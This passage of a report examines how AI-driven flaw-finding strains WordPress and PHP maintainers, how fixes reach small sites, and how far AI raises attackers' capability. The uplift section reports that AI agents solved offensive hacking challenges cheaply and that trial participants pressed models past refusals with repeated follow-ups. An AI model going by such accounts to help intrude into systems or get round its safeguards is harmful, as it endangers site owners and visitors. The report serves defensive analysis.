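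Narrower rules save time, but minor flaws can matter in combination, as wp2shell showed. In *Rudy Faile on How WordPress Is Fighting Exploding AI-Driven Vulnerabilities*, Wrigley (2026) interviews the head of security operations at Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com. One theme is that patching only high-severity flaws may no longer be enough.

WordPress turned its AI tool for checking reports into one that searches the core for new flaws. WordPress also joined a programme in which Anthropic scans open-source projects for free. Release notes up to the end of October list eight fixes credited to Anthropic, at least some of which came from these scans.

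### Seven closed reports for every published flaw

The PHP project's figures give a better idea of how many reports are real. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, writes that between 1 July and 14 October the team published 15 CVEs and closed 106 reports that were duplicates, couldn't be reproduced or didn't describe vulnerabilities.

106 ÷ 15 ≈ 7 closed reports per CVE

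If each CVE came from one report, about one in eight of the 121 resolved reports led to a CVE. The share of reports that were correct is probably higher, because duplicate reports of a real flaw are also correct. The 121 reports exclude the backlog, whose size Daubois doesn't give.

The team consists of volunteers and developers paid by the PHP Foundation. According to Daubois, ruling out a false crash report takes them as long as confirming a real one. If each report took half a working day, the 121 reports would have taken about 60 days, 53 of them spent on reports that led to no CVE. The period had about 75 working days, so one person doing all the checking would have had about three weeks left to write fixes.

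Some of the closed reports were still useful, because a bug that isn't a vulnerability may be worth fixing anyway, and fixing it stops other people from reporting it again. Barron (2026) announced in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* that the Foundation had hired a developer for a short period to fix such bugs.

*Triaging the AI Horde* (2026), from the newsletter Adventures in Nodeland, describes the same pressure on a maintainer of Node.js, software that runs JavaScript on servers. The maintainer checks 20 to 40 reports a week, and almost all are now written by AI. AI-written reports can describe real flaws, but Patchstack saw a significant increase in worthless ones in 2025.

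Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the programming language Go, thinks maintainers should stop giving outside reports special treatment. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), he argues that now that maintainers can find possible flaws by running the same models themselves, the hard part is deciding which flaws are real, and a stranger can't help much with that. He also thinks secrecy matters less than it did, since attackers can use their own models to find flaws.

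PHP2Shell supports only part of this argument. Two organisations reported it on the same day, so attackers might have found it even if it had been kept secret. However, an earlier AI scan by the PHP Foundation had missed it.

### From report to release

The PHP Foundation (2026) explains that its team has to triage and validate every report, then classify, fix, review and merge the valid ones. After that comes the release. AI helps mainly with the early steps:

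| Step | What it involves | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | deciding what to read first and spotting duplicates | groups reports that share a cause |
| Reproduction | triggering the flaw on a normal installation | follows the attack through the code and checks the claimed harm |
| Classification | deciding whether it is a vulnerability, and how severe | recommends an answer at WordPress, but people decide |
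| Repair and review | changing the code without breaking other software | possibly drafts, but a person writes or reviews every patch at PHP |
| Testing | checking the fix on every supported version | little reported, though ordinary scripts help |
| Coordinated release | getting the fix to everyone who distributes the software | little reported |

PHP uses Daybreak Red, an OpenAI model restricted to approved defenders, to reproduce reported problems. Daubois says a person always tries to reproduce the problem before the reporter receives an analysis. This limits how much time AI can save, but it also protects the project if a model wrongly labels a real flaw a false alarm.

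Repair can take much longer than checking. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, Barnes (2026) interviewed the engineer who handled communication for the PHP2Shell fix. Dusch explained that the faulty pattern could occur in many places and that missing one would mean another release. This happened in November, although three full-time developers had worked on the code day and night.

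A coordinated release depends on many outsiders. The PHP team publishes only source code, so the makers of Linux systems such as Debian and Red Hat have to turn it into installable packages. The team also helped coordinate fixes for PHP versions it no longer supports and gave firewall companies time to write rules. One distributor, Chainguard, published its repaired version more than six hours early, according to Barnes. Dusch said that people can now turn a patch into an exploit much faster, so a mistake like this gives attackers a longer head start than it once did.

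Publishing the details can add further delay. GitHub, which issues CVE numbers for many projects, now takes weeks to review some of its advisories. PHP avoids the queue by assigning its own numbers, but a small plugin's author may not be able to do that.

### Plugins without a fix

Patchstack reports that developers had not fixed 46% of the WordPress flaws of 2025 in time for public disclosure. If the same share applied to the 12,986 flaws that WPVulnerability recorded from January to November 2026, nearly 6,000 would have become public without a fix.

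The share of flaws listed as unpatched varies a great deal from week to week. Wordfence listed 161 unpatched flaws out of 247 (65%) in the week ending 1 March, and 67 out of 223 (30%) in a week in late July. One company publishing the results of a large search of abandoned plugins could easily shift a single week's figure, so these two weeks do not show a trend.

Patchstack's 46% includes both flaws that were fixed late and flaws that will never be fixed. WPVulnerability's data include a later check, at least for themes. On 1 December, 740 of the 1,107 theme flaws published in 2026 (67%) still had no fix. WPVulnerability also finds that a growing share of flaws is in plugins and themes that nobody will ever patch.

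Flaws go unfixed mostly because of who writes this software. Casares notes that the makers of plugins and themes range from large companies to one developer working in their spare time. Someone who wrote a free booking calendar for a friend's guest house in 2019 may never have earned anything from it, and may since have changed jobs and stopped reading the plugin's email. Even a developer who still cares may not know how to fix the flaw or have the money to hire someone who does. Neither Patchstack nor WPVulnerability breaks down unfixed flaws by cause.

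Cheap AI searches make this worse because they can produce reports about abandoned plugins as easily as about active ones. If the plugin's author doesn't reply, the finder must either keep quiet about a flaw that criminals may also find or publish it without a fix. A site owner who learns of the flaw can switch the plugin off, but a shop may be unable to operate without its payment plugin.

Patchstack offers plugin authors a free programme that receives and checks reports for them. More than 800 developers had joined by its last published count, a small number for a repository with over 60,000 plugins, though one developer may have several. Patchstack expects the EU's Cyber Resilience Act to make plugin developers legally responsible for dealing with flaws. That would give companies a reason to act, but it wouldn't help when a plugin's author has disappeared.

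### Scans and money for maintainers

Alpha-Omega, a project that funds open-source security, paid for the PHP Foundation's new Ecosystem Security Team. Laravel News' *The PHP Foundation Launches an Ecosystem Security Team* reports that the team's leader, Dusch, got a full-time post for six months. Alpha-Omega also helped the Foundation scan PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In its description of the scan, the Foundation doesn't say how many flaws were found. The scan missed the PHP2Shell attack, which Calif later found through OpenAI's Patch the Planet. This difference is weak evidence about the two models, because Calif also started later and had a team of specialists.

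Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency had paid for PHP's 2024 audit, but the repair stalled after the problem was found. OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) argues that funders should pay for expertise, testing and maintenance as well as audits. Money would have solved only part of PHP's problem, and the security team has also started changing its process so that it can decide by majority.

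Some help is meant for smaller projects. In *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026), the PHP Foundation describes working with Alpha-Omega on Scrutineer, a shared tool that lets more people scan PHP projects and report what they find in a consistent form. *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), also from the Foundation, offers a neutral second opinion when a maintainer and a reporter disagree, and help against floods of poor AI-generated reports. In June, WordPress' *Protect The Shire* (2026) announced an effort to make all the code in its plugin and theme directories as secure as possible. Much of that work is not public, so it is hard for outsiders to judge.

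More scanning also creates more work. According to *A New Threat Landscape Meets A New Kind of Defender* (2026), Wordfence built a second AI tool to sort the findings of its AI scanner, PRISM, and the reports from its bug bounty programme. A large company can afford both tools, but the author of a free plugin still has to write fixes for the reports that remain after sorting.

### A backlog or a permanent load

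The flood of reports may ease if AI is clearing out a limited stock of old flaws. Maintainers would then face a few hard years, after which the software would be safer and reports rarer. But the load will last if developers keep adding flaws, perhaps faster than before because AI now writes much of their code.

WordPress core offers some support for the hopeful reading. Its flaw count rose almost fivefold between 2025 and 2026, and developers are unlikely to have made five times as many mistakes. PHP2Shell and the WordPress flaw that attackers targeted in September were many years old. The count has also fallen before, from 101 core flaws in 2017 to 46 in 2018 and 14 in 2024, according to Casares's data. But that may be because fewer people were looking for flaws, and both wp2shell flaws were in code from recent versions.

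The count of recorded flaws in plugins has risen every year since 2020, from 812 to 10,925 by 21 November 2026, and most of that rise came before capable AI agents. New plugins appear all the time, and anyone can now have a model write one. The database doesn't record who or what wrote the faulty code, so it is unknown how many of the new flaws are in AI-written code.

A simple calculation shows why the numbers for 2026 can't settle the question. Suppose, with invented figures, that a program has 1,000 hidden flaws, developers add 50 a year and researchers find 5% of the stock a year. They find 50, so the stock stays level. Then AI raises the share they find to 30%. The next table compares what happens if developers go on adding 50 flaws a year with what happens if AI-written code raises that to 150:

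| Year after the change | Flaws found if 50 are added a year | Flaws found if 150 are added a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 225 | 255 |
| 3 | 173 | 224 |
| 5 | 110 | 186 |
| Long run | 50 | 150 |

In the first year the two columns are identical. In the long run, researchers find as many flaws each year as developers add, however good the search is. Better searching leaves fewer flaws hidden at any time, which is what matters to someone running a site, but the maintainers' work falls permanently only if developers add fewer flaws. Valsorda suggests running AI checks automatically whenever a project's code changes, which could catch new flaws before they reach anyone's site.

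The calculation doesn't account for better models finding flaws that earlier ones couldn't. A project that has worked through one model's findings may face many more when the next model comes out.

Researchers could test the two readings by recording when each flaw entered the code. Mostly old flaws would mean that people are clearing a backlog, while a growing share less than a year old would mean that new code is adding to it. Duplicates would also help, because researchers could use them to estimate how many flaws a program has. If one team finds 40 flaws and another finds 30, with 12 in common, the program would have about 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100, assuming the searches were independent and every flaw was equally easy to find. Real searches often use similar models that miss the same flaws, so the estimate would usually be too low. PHP's 106 closed reports can't be used this way, because Daubois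 doesn't separate duplicates from false alarms.

False alarms may not decline even if real flaws become rarer, because a model asked to find a flaw in sound code may still report one. Maintainers could then have to read twenty or fifty reports for each one they need to fix.

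## Protection that reaches small sites

A fix protects only the sites that have installed it. AI searches for security flaws have increased the number of fixes, so small sites now depend more on how quickly updates reach them and on defenses that can stop attacks until then.

### How quickly fixes arrive

The best public figures for WordPress core cover major versions. According to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of WordPress version 6 for websites* (2026), hardly any WordPress 6 sites ran version 6.9 on 1 December 2025. A month later 32.4% did, and by 25 April 2026, 71.1% did. Version 6.8 had spread at a similar pace earlier in 2025, but at least seven months after its release, 21% of WordPress 6 sites still ran an older version.

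Security fixes probably reach small sites faster than major WordPress versions do. Some owners put off major versions because an upgrade can change how a site works, but minor releases with security fixes install themselves by default, even on old versions. A choir's website on version 5.9 may therefore be years behind and still have the latest core fixes. *WordPress Statistics for 2026*, which uses W3Techs data, reports that 5.8% of WordPress sites run version 5 and 2.5% run version 4 or older. Only sites on versions before 4.7, which are part of that 2.5%, are too old to get core fixes.

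Nobody seems to publish an update rate for plugins, which have most of the flaws. WordPress.org could probably measure it, because every site checks WordPress.org's update server about once an hour for new versions of the core, plugins and themes, according to Wordfence's *Hacking 27% of the Web via WordPress Auto-Update*. Even if every site installed every update, it would still be exposed to the many plugin flaws that become public without a fix.

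PHP is further behind. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of PHP versions for websites* (2026) gives the shares for 6 November 2026 as 66.2% on PHP 8, 26.1% on PHP 7 and 7.6% on PHP 5. The PHP project still supports only versions 8.2 to 8.5, which account for 80.0% of PHP 8 sites according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of PHP version 8 for websites* (2026):

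66.2% × 80.0% ≈ 53% of PHP sites on a supported version

The other 47% are on versions that no longer get regular fixes. The PHP2Shell emergency hardly changed this. By the same calculation, the share on supported versions rose by about 2.5 percentage points in October, compared with 1.4 points in September.

The share of sites that PHP2Shell could still hit could be higher or lower than 47%. According to *php2shell* (Deniz, 2026), the PHP project published minimal back-ports (fixes adapted to older software) of the October fix for versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1. Hosts and the makers of Linux systems can also produce their own. But a site on a supported version is still vulnerable if nobody has installed the latest release.

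### Automatic and forced updates

Automatic updates suit small sites best because they work even if the owner has forgotten the site exists. WordPress can also force sites to install an urgent plugin fix. It did this in June 2022 for Ninja Forms, which had over a million installations, and about a year later for Jetpack, according to TechRadar's *WordPress force installs update on 5 million sites following security worry*.

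The forced core update of July 2026 is the best recent evidence that forced updates work. Eye Security, a company that responded to wp2shell attacks, thinks the update almost certainly saved a very large number of sites, and Wordfence and CrowdSec hold similar views. These are judgements, because no one has compared sites that received the update with sites that did not. The update may have missed sites that had automatic updates switched off.

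A faulty update can also stop later automatic updates, as WordPress 4.9.3 did. Wordfence told owners to install version 4.9.4 by hand, and some hosts did it for their customers. A site whose host did nothing and whose owner never logged in would have stayed on 4.9.3 without any sign of trouble. This is why Wordfence advised owners in July to confirm that the wp2shell update had finished.

### Updates that carry a backdoor

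A system that can install a fix on millions of sites overnight can do the same with malicious code. Wordfence once found a flaw in WordPress's update server that might have let an attacker send malware to as many as 27% of all websites.

Attackers can also take over individual plugins. *The summer AI started finding holes in WordPress* (Andersen, 2026) describes a case from April in which attackers gained the ability, over three days, to publish updates for more than 25 plugins in the official repository. Michael Andersen cleaned hacked WordPress sites that summer for the company Marginal, but his figures for this case are second-hand. The attackers gained access to three plugins through their sale and to eight through passwords that developers had reused elsewhere. The updates looked routine but created a hidden administrator account. Andersen says they exposed about 800,000 sites, many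 of which installed them automatically overnight. In this case, owners who had followed the standard advice to turn on automatic updates were worse off than those who had not.

In July, Wordfence's AI agent PRISM caught a similar attack early. Wordfence (2026) reports that someone, probably using the developer's stolen access, planted a backdoor in a video plugin with about 20,000 active installations. PRISM flagged the code 111 minutes later. Wordfence's staff confirmed the finding within ten minutes, and WordPress.org blocked downloads of the plugin 26 minutes after that.

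PRISM's speed helped mainly because WordPress.org had recently begun holding new plugin releases back from automatic updates for up to 24 hours while its own AI agent reviews the changes. Sites check for updates about once an hour, so without the hold many could have installed the backdoor before PRISM flagged it. WordPress.org confirmed that it had not yet distributed the release, so only owners who updated by hand or through another service could have received it.

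It is unclear whether WordPress.org's own check would have caught the backdoor. Wordfence doesn't say how many harmless updates PRISM flags or how many backdoors it misses, so we can't work out a detection rate from this one success. A planted backdoor may be easier to recognise than an accidental flaw, because code that lets a stranger log in as administrator has no legitimate purpose.

The hold may also delay genuine security fixes by up to a day unless WordPress.org makes exceptions for them, and attackers often reach the most popular targets within hours. A shorter hold would get fixes to owners sooner but leave less time to catch a backdoor. In a comment on Wordfence's post, the plugin's developer complained that Wordfence had spread unnecessary fear by telling everyone to delete the plugin, since automatic updates had never delivered the bad version.

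### When the host installs the fix

On shared hosting, one PHP installation can serve many customers, so the host can protect them all with a single update, as DreamHost and WordPress.com did in October. For owners who have never heard of PHP, the host's patch is the only real protection against a PHP flaw.

It works well when the new version differs from the old one only by the fix. Moving a site from PHP 7 to PHP 8 is harder because old plugins and themes may stop working, so a host that forces the change may break its customers' sites. Deniz reports that in October, five people with five subscriptions to Anthropic's Claude prepared more than 300 of a client's websites for the PHP update in 24 hours. About 100 were already in order. Another 100 needed a new operating system or a different server, and the last 100 needed changes to their own code. Claude read error logs and adapted old code,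 and people reviewed and tested every site before switching it over.

Even if all five had worked around the clock, they would have spent 120 hours, or 24 minutes per site. This suggests that AI can make modernising neglected sites much less work, though Deniz doesn't compare it with doing the job without AI. Deniz promotes a website-management tool in the same post.

Patching is harder to track when an owner's sites are spread over several hosts. *Firefighting PHP2Shell for Agencies at Scale* (Taylor, 2026) describes web agencies that had to work out which client sites still ran vulnerable PHP and then chase the right host for each one. Back-ported fixes made this harder, because a server running a repaired old version can look vulnerable if someone checks only the version number. Taylor's company sells a tool for this job.

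### What hosts' defences block

A web application firewall can protect a site before it has installed a security update, or when no update exists, if the host or a security company has written a rule that blocks the attack.

The largest test of whether this works comes from Patchstack, a company that sells such rules. *The Myth of Secure Hosting* (Wolcott, Virkus and colleagues, 2026) describes how Patchstack set up a clean, current WordPress site at each of 18 hosting companies and switched on every security feature the host offered. Patchstack then installed plugin versions with 30 known flaws and attacked each flaw with a simple, undisguised exploit. On average, the hosts blocked 25.89% of the attacks, or about eight of the 30. In an earlier Patchstack test of 11 flaws in five hosting environments, 87.8% of the attacks got through.

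The results depended heavily on the type of attack:

| Attack | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| Uploading a malicious file | 60% |
| All 30 flaws | 26% |
| Turning a visitor into an administrator | 12% |
| Sending a request in a logged-in user's name | 0% |

A malicious file looks much the same whichever plugin lets it in, so one general rule can stop many such attacks. A request that exploits a missing permission check has no such recognizable feature, so somebody has to write a new rule for each flaw in each plugin.

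The same commercial firewall also performed very differently from host to host. Wolcott and colleagues think some hosts switch on only part of it, perhaps because strict rules would block legitimate visitors. A firewall's name on a host's sales page is therefore weak evidence of which attacks the host stops.

The test is only partly independent. Patchstack's staff chose the flaws and wrote the exploits, and a poor result for hosts helps sell Patchstack's product. Two outside observers helped validate the methods and know which hosts took part, but Patchstack hasn't published the names, so customers can't look up their own host. One of the observers co-founded the site webhosting.today, which told its readers that these attacks hit customers every day. That claim is too strong, because the two flaws that no host blocked are of a kind that attackers can rarely use on a large scale. Even without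 those two, the average would be about 28%, so they don't explain the poor result.

The 26% figure also doesn't apply to the best-known emergencies. Hosts had firewall rules ready soon after the wp2shell fix, and Cloudflare (2026) announced on 21 October that it had switched on rules against PHP2Shell before the official disclosure. The hosts in Patchstack's test did badly on many lesser-known plugin flaws, which are also the kind that cheap AI searches would add most.

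On 27 October, Cloudflare (2026) publicly challenged security researchers to get past its PHP2Shell rules. Deniz reported two days later that someone had succeeded. The bypass supports the view of PHP developer Gina Peter Banyard, quoted by Tsai, that updating PHP was the only real mitigation. But one expert's success against an announced target doesn't mean that ordinary attackers could repeat it, and the rules may still have stopped nearly all the crude attempts that week.

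### Ten thousand sites

A small calculation shows how update speed and attack speed combine. Suppose that 10,000 sites use a plugin whose developer has just released a fix. Nobody publishes real update rates for plugins, so assume that 70% of the sites update within a day and 90% within 30 days, at a steady pace in each period.

After five hours, 7,000 × 5/24 ≈ 1,458 sites have updated. After three days the number is 7,000 + 2,000 × 2/29 ≈ 7,138. The last column applies the average from Patchstack's test:

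| Attacks start after | Sites updated | Sites still open | Still open if hosts block 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 1,458 | 8,542 | 6,330 |
| 3 days | 7,138 | 2,862 | 2,121 |
| 30 days | 9,000 | 1,000 | 741 |

An open site isn't necessarily a compromised one, because the attacker still has to reach it and the exploit has to work there.

The top row is the least certain. The number of sites still vulnerable when the attacks began could be as low as 3,000 if every automatic update arrived within the first five hours, or nearly all 10,000 if WordPress.org held the release back for those five hours.

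Raising the first-day and 30-day update rates helps at different times. If 85% of sites updated on the first day instead of 70%, the number still open after three days would fall by about half, to 1,466. Raising the share updated within 30 days from 90% to 95% would barely change the three-day number, leaving 2,828 sites open, but it would halve the number still open after a month. Attackers keep using plugin flaws for more than a year, so the last few hundred sites remain worth attacking.

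### Removing unused plugins

An attack on a plugin fails if the site doesn't have the plugin. All 30 attacks in Patchstack's test depended on plugins that the testers had added to an otherwise clean site. Owners need to delete unused plugins rather than just deactivate them, because deactivating a plugin usually leaves its code on the server. Deletion is also often the only remedy for a plugin that no one maintains, and it removes one way for a backdoored update to reach the site.

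No one seems to have measured how many attacks this prevents. Suppose each plugin had a 2% chance per year of a flaw that leads to a break-in. A site with 20 plugins would then have a 33% chance of at least one such flaw, and a site with ten plugins would have an 18% chance. Real plugins vary too much for these figures to be exact, but halving the number of plugins would cut the risk by nearly half.

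Removing plugins would not have stopped wp2shell or PHP2Shell, because neither depended on a plugin. The job also requires someone who knows what each plugin does. A new volunteer who finds 25 plugins on a school's website may reasonably be afraid to remove any of them.

### Intruders who stay after the update

An update repairs the flaw that let an attacker in, but it doesn't undo what the attacker did afterwards. A new version of WordPress may overwrite malicious code hidden in a core file, but it doesn't remove extra administrator accounts, fake plugins or changes to the database. The attacker can use any of these to get back in without the original flaw.

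On one of the sites Marginal cleaned, Andersen found a scheduled database job that created a new administrator account whenever someone deleted the old one. On another, the intruder had added files that made the security plugin skip certain locations. Some sites had been publishing the intruder's articles since May, slowly enough that no one noticed. Most of the sites ran versions that were vulnerable to wp2shell, but Andersen could not always tell how the attackers had got in. That flaw became public in July, so whoever was publishing articles in May must have got in another way, unless someone had found the flaw earlier.

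One flaw can also let in several attackers. Cosquiere (2026), in *Forensic analysis of a wp2shell WordPress compromise*, found traces of two separate operators on one hacked site, along with four places where they could keep their access. An owner who removed the first intruder's account and saw the site working normally would have missed the second intruder.

Malware scanners are supposed to find what intruders leave behind. Most look for files that match known malicious code or differ from the official copies. Many hosts run one for all their customers. Aaron Campbell, who works for the malware-detection company Monarx, explains in *Aaron D Campbell on Navigating WordPress Security in the AI Era* (Wrigley, 2026) that hosts often offer its software under their own name. When new malware appears at one host, Monarx can block it at the others, so an attack on one site may help protect sites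 elsewhere. Andersen's account gives some support from outside the company for detection by hosts, which discovered several of the infections before Marginal did. Marginal found out when the hosts took the sites offline.

Scanners that look only at files can miss an infection stored elsewhere. Dubey (2026), in *Cleaning 60+ WordPress Installs on a Fully-Infected WHM Server*, describes sites that had rogue administrators again an hour after a file scan reported them clean. Monarx's *The WordPress infection that rebuilds itself faster than you can delete it* (2026) reports malware that also survives in the database, in scheduled tasks and on neighbouring sites under the same hosting account. Cleaning one site at a time doesn't work against this malware, because a neighbouring site can reinfect the one just cleaned.

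Owners can't reliably spot an infection by looking at their site either. The FBI warned in November that the Gootloader malware had infected over 1,000 WordPress sites. Owners who opened their own site saw a normal page (Koudal, 2026, *FBI Gootloader warning*). Some learned of the infection from the police. Police in Denmark and other countries removed the code from many websites and notified the people affected (Martinsen, 2026, *Stor aktion*). Such operations can help owners who do nothing themselves, but they come after the damage and target only a few criminal groups.

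Backups let an owner restore a copy of the site made before the break-in, if one exists. Melapress' *What it took to recover a compromised 40-site WordPress network* reports that a non-profit political organisation had no backups when attackers hit its network of about 40 local sites in 2024. If a site keeps 30 days of backups and an intruder who arrived in May isn't discovered until August, every copy is infected. Wordfence therefore warns against restoring an old backup without checking it. Restoring a backup also brings back the site's old flaws until someone updates it, and it can't undo the theft of customer data.

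Backups stored with the host may be lost if the host deletes a hacked site. Wordfence advises owners to download a copy of the site before doing anything else, because many hosts delete the whole site as soon as they learn of the infection, to protect their other customers. Losing the site could hurt a small business, such as a bakery, more than the spam that attackers put on it.

After a clean-up, even a careful specialist can say only that they found nothing more, which doesn't prove the site is clean. Andersen acknowledges this limit in Marginal's own work and admits to being uncomfortable with it. A small organisation that needs more certainty may do better to rebuild its site from fresh software and copy over only the text and pictures.

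### Who bears the cost

Clean-up is expensive compared with what small sites cost to run. Freelock's *WordPress Malware Removal Service* starts at $3,000, and most cases take one to three days. Other firms may charge less, but $3,000 would pay for 25 years of hosting at $10 a month.

Prevention costs much less per site when one team does it for many. Deniz's group worked at most 120 hours, which at $100 an hour would cost $12,000, or $40 for each of the 300 sites. If a clean-up costs $3,000, spending $40 per site saves money when it prevents a break-in at more than about one site in 75. PHP2Shell alone probably didn't pose that much risk to an ordinary site in October, but modernising the sites also protected them against other old flaws. An owner who hired a specialist to modernise one neglected site would pay far more than $40, because the specialist would first have to learn how the site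 works.

Large hosts can act on an even bigger scale. Falcon Internet, citing Shadowserver, reports that the 1.44 million hacked WordPress instances linked to SocGholish were spread over 271,176 internet addresses but only 7,550 networks. That is about 190 instances per network, so the operators of those networks could in principle have reached all the owners.

Hosts have limited reason to do so. They pay for firewalls and scanners and handle the complaints when a strict rule blocks a real customer, while much of the harm from a hacked site falls on its visitors. Campbell says some hosts include malware protection only in their more expensive packages. The smallest sites are usually on the cheapest ones. The 30-day delay for users of Wordfence's free version has a similar effect. They received the rule against wp2shell four weeks after mass exploitation began.

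On a self-managed server, which an owner rents empty and sets up, one person has to do all of this work. In October that person had to hear about the emergency, find the right PHP package, install it and check that the site still worked, and then do much of it again in November. For most small organisations, it is probably safer to use a hosting company that installs PHP and WordPress fixes for its customers. A club with a skilled and attentive volunteer may manage this better than a careless host, but volunteers take holidays and move away.

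## How large the uplift is: estimates and disagreements

How much small organisations and their hosts should spend on protection depends partly on how many additional break-ins AI will cause. Nobody has measured this for websites. The closest evidence comes from experiments with volunteers and from government forecasts, which are better guides to what attackers could do than to how many small sites they will hack.

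### The same attackers with and without AI

Uplift is the difference between what attackers do with AI and what the same attackers would have done without it, so a count of AI-assisted attacks isn't enough to estimate it. If criminals carry out 1,000 attacks a month and the share that uses AI rises from 10% to 50%, AI-assisted attacks grow fivefold, but the total number of attacks stays the same.

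Novices, skilled criminals and states need separate estimates because they lack different things. A novice may be unable to write an exploit at all, while a state agency may already have more exploits than it uses. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made this separation in January 2024. NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* forecast the uplift for the next two years on a scale that runs from minimal through moderate and plain "uplift" to significant:

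| Attackers | Phishing and passwords | Malware and exploits | Spreading inside a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly capable states | uplift | realistic possibility of uplift | minimal |
| Organised crime and other capable groups | uplift | minimal | minimal |
| Novices | significant, from a low base | moderate, from a low base | none |

Analysts drew on secret intelligence, industry knowledge and published research to make these judgements. A large uplift "from a low base" can still leave a novice less dangerous than a skilled criminal without AI.

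*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* splits uplift into parts that researchers can estimate separately. One part is volume uplift, the ratio of the number of attack attempts with AI to the number without it. If AI doubles the number of attackers and each makes three times as many attempts, the volume uplift is 6.

Six times as many attempts won't necessarily produce six times as many break-ins. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) points out that a defence that stops a technique once will typically stop every repeat of it. If a site is patched against an exploit, for example, all six attempts to use that exploit will fail. But if an agent makes six different attempts, each with an independent 10% chance of success, at least one succeeds about 47% of the time (1 − 0.9⁶).

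Another part is target uplift, which lets attackers move from small victims to larger and better-defended ones. This shift probably wouldn't help small sites much, because attackers can keep running scripts against them while pursuing larger targets.

### A trial with 157 people

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned the research institution RAND to run a randomised trial of uplift. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which tested 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had AI tools, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and half had none. All of them tried to complete attack chains, the series of steps that make up a whole intrusion.

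On the easiest of the three chains, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with a technical background. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, so they could be due to chance.

AI may still have made a difference. Suppose each group had 40 novices, and 30% completed the chain without AI and 48% with it. The margin of error would be about plus or minus 21 points, so the true effect could be anything from a slight drop to a completion rate more than twice as high. A trial of this size can detect only a very large effect, especially after the researchers divide people by skill.

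Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These differences were not statistically significant either. If AI helped some weaker novices finish when they would otherwise have given up, the novices who finished with AI and those who finished without it were not equally skilled.

AI helped novices most with the early questions. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue. A real beginner might otherwise give up in the first hour, so this help could increase the number of attackers even if it doesn't make any of them very skilled.

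The trial may understate what criminals gain. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. A criminal can use a model with weaker safeguards and has more than a day to practise. The tasks covered networks, operating systems and software flaws in general, so the results don't directly give a rate for attacks on WordPress sites.

### The same tasks with newer agents

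The trial, which RAND published on 28 May 2026, was out of date within a month. Four weeks later, some of the same researchers published a retest, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). They gave the tasks to Claude Code, running versions of Claude that were publicly sold that April. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, and the total cost was less than $20. The human participants in the original trial had eight hours and chatbots from August 2025.

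The researchers gave the agent simple instructions with no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung. They ran the agent themselves instead of recruiting new novices, so this was not a randomised trial. They also knew the tasks could be solved. But the volunteers had almost never completed the harder tasks, and the researchers' advantages seem too small to explain such a large gap.

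The cost figure may be somewhat too low for a fresh target, because in at least one case a model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left on the same system. Real sites can be in that condition too. For example, a club's site that still has a hidden administrator account from last year's break-in would be cheaper for the next agent to take over.

Rapid change is a general problem for human trials. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such studies. The remedies they describe include standard task sets and numbered versions of test systems, which should make it easier to repeat a trial when a new model comes out.

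Hacking contests involve more people but provide a weaker comparison. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one of the 36 challenges, compared with 46% of the others. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human teams overall but only 1.69 times among the top 5% of teams, and the best human team beat the best AI team.

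Teams chose which category to enter, so those with agents may have been more motivated or better prepared. Sources also disagree about whether AI helps or hurts beginners. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports weaker outcomes for less-skilled teams with AI, while Help Net Security reports the largest advantage in solve rates among lower-ranked teams. Speed may explain some of this disagreement, since AI teams were slightly slower on average but several times faster among the top teams.

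*The AI Accelerated Cyber Team*, by Hack The Box, which ran the contest, counts the teams that solved every challenge in the company's yearly events for businesses. Two teams did so in 2024, three in 2025 and 15 in 2026. The challenges and entrants change from year to year, so this is only weak evidence of uplift, but it fits the jump that RAND found.

### Official assessments and earlier forecasts

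The newest official assessment is the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published on 1 December 2026. Its summary says that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for all organisations. An AISI test prompted the assessment. Two models had solved AISI's hardest practice network, which contained no planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* adds that one model got in on every run, and that the NCSC now considers risk analyses from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date.

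A hardened network is a much more difficult target than a choir's website, so the result suggests that the best models could probably break into many small sites, and that attackers who leave those sites alone do so because of cost or lack of interest. It doesn't show how many attackers have such a model or what they would use it for.

AISI also tracks how long a task models can complete. It measures a task by the time a human expert would need, and it looks for the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months, a figure that also appears in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and newer models have since done better than earlier projections. The revision makes a big difference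 over a year:

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times the task length, against 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9 times

The laboratories' own assessments also mainly measure what their models can do. OpenAI's "High" label, for example, is not based on a comparison with what criminals could do without the model. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

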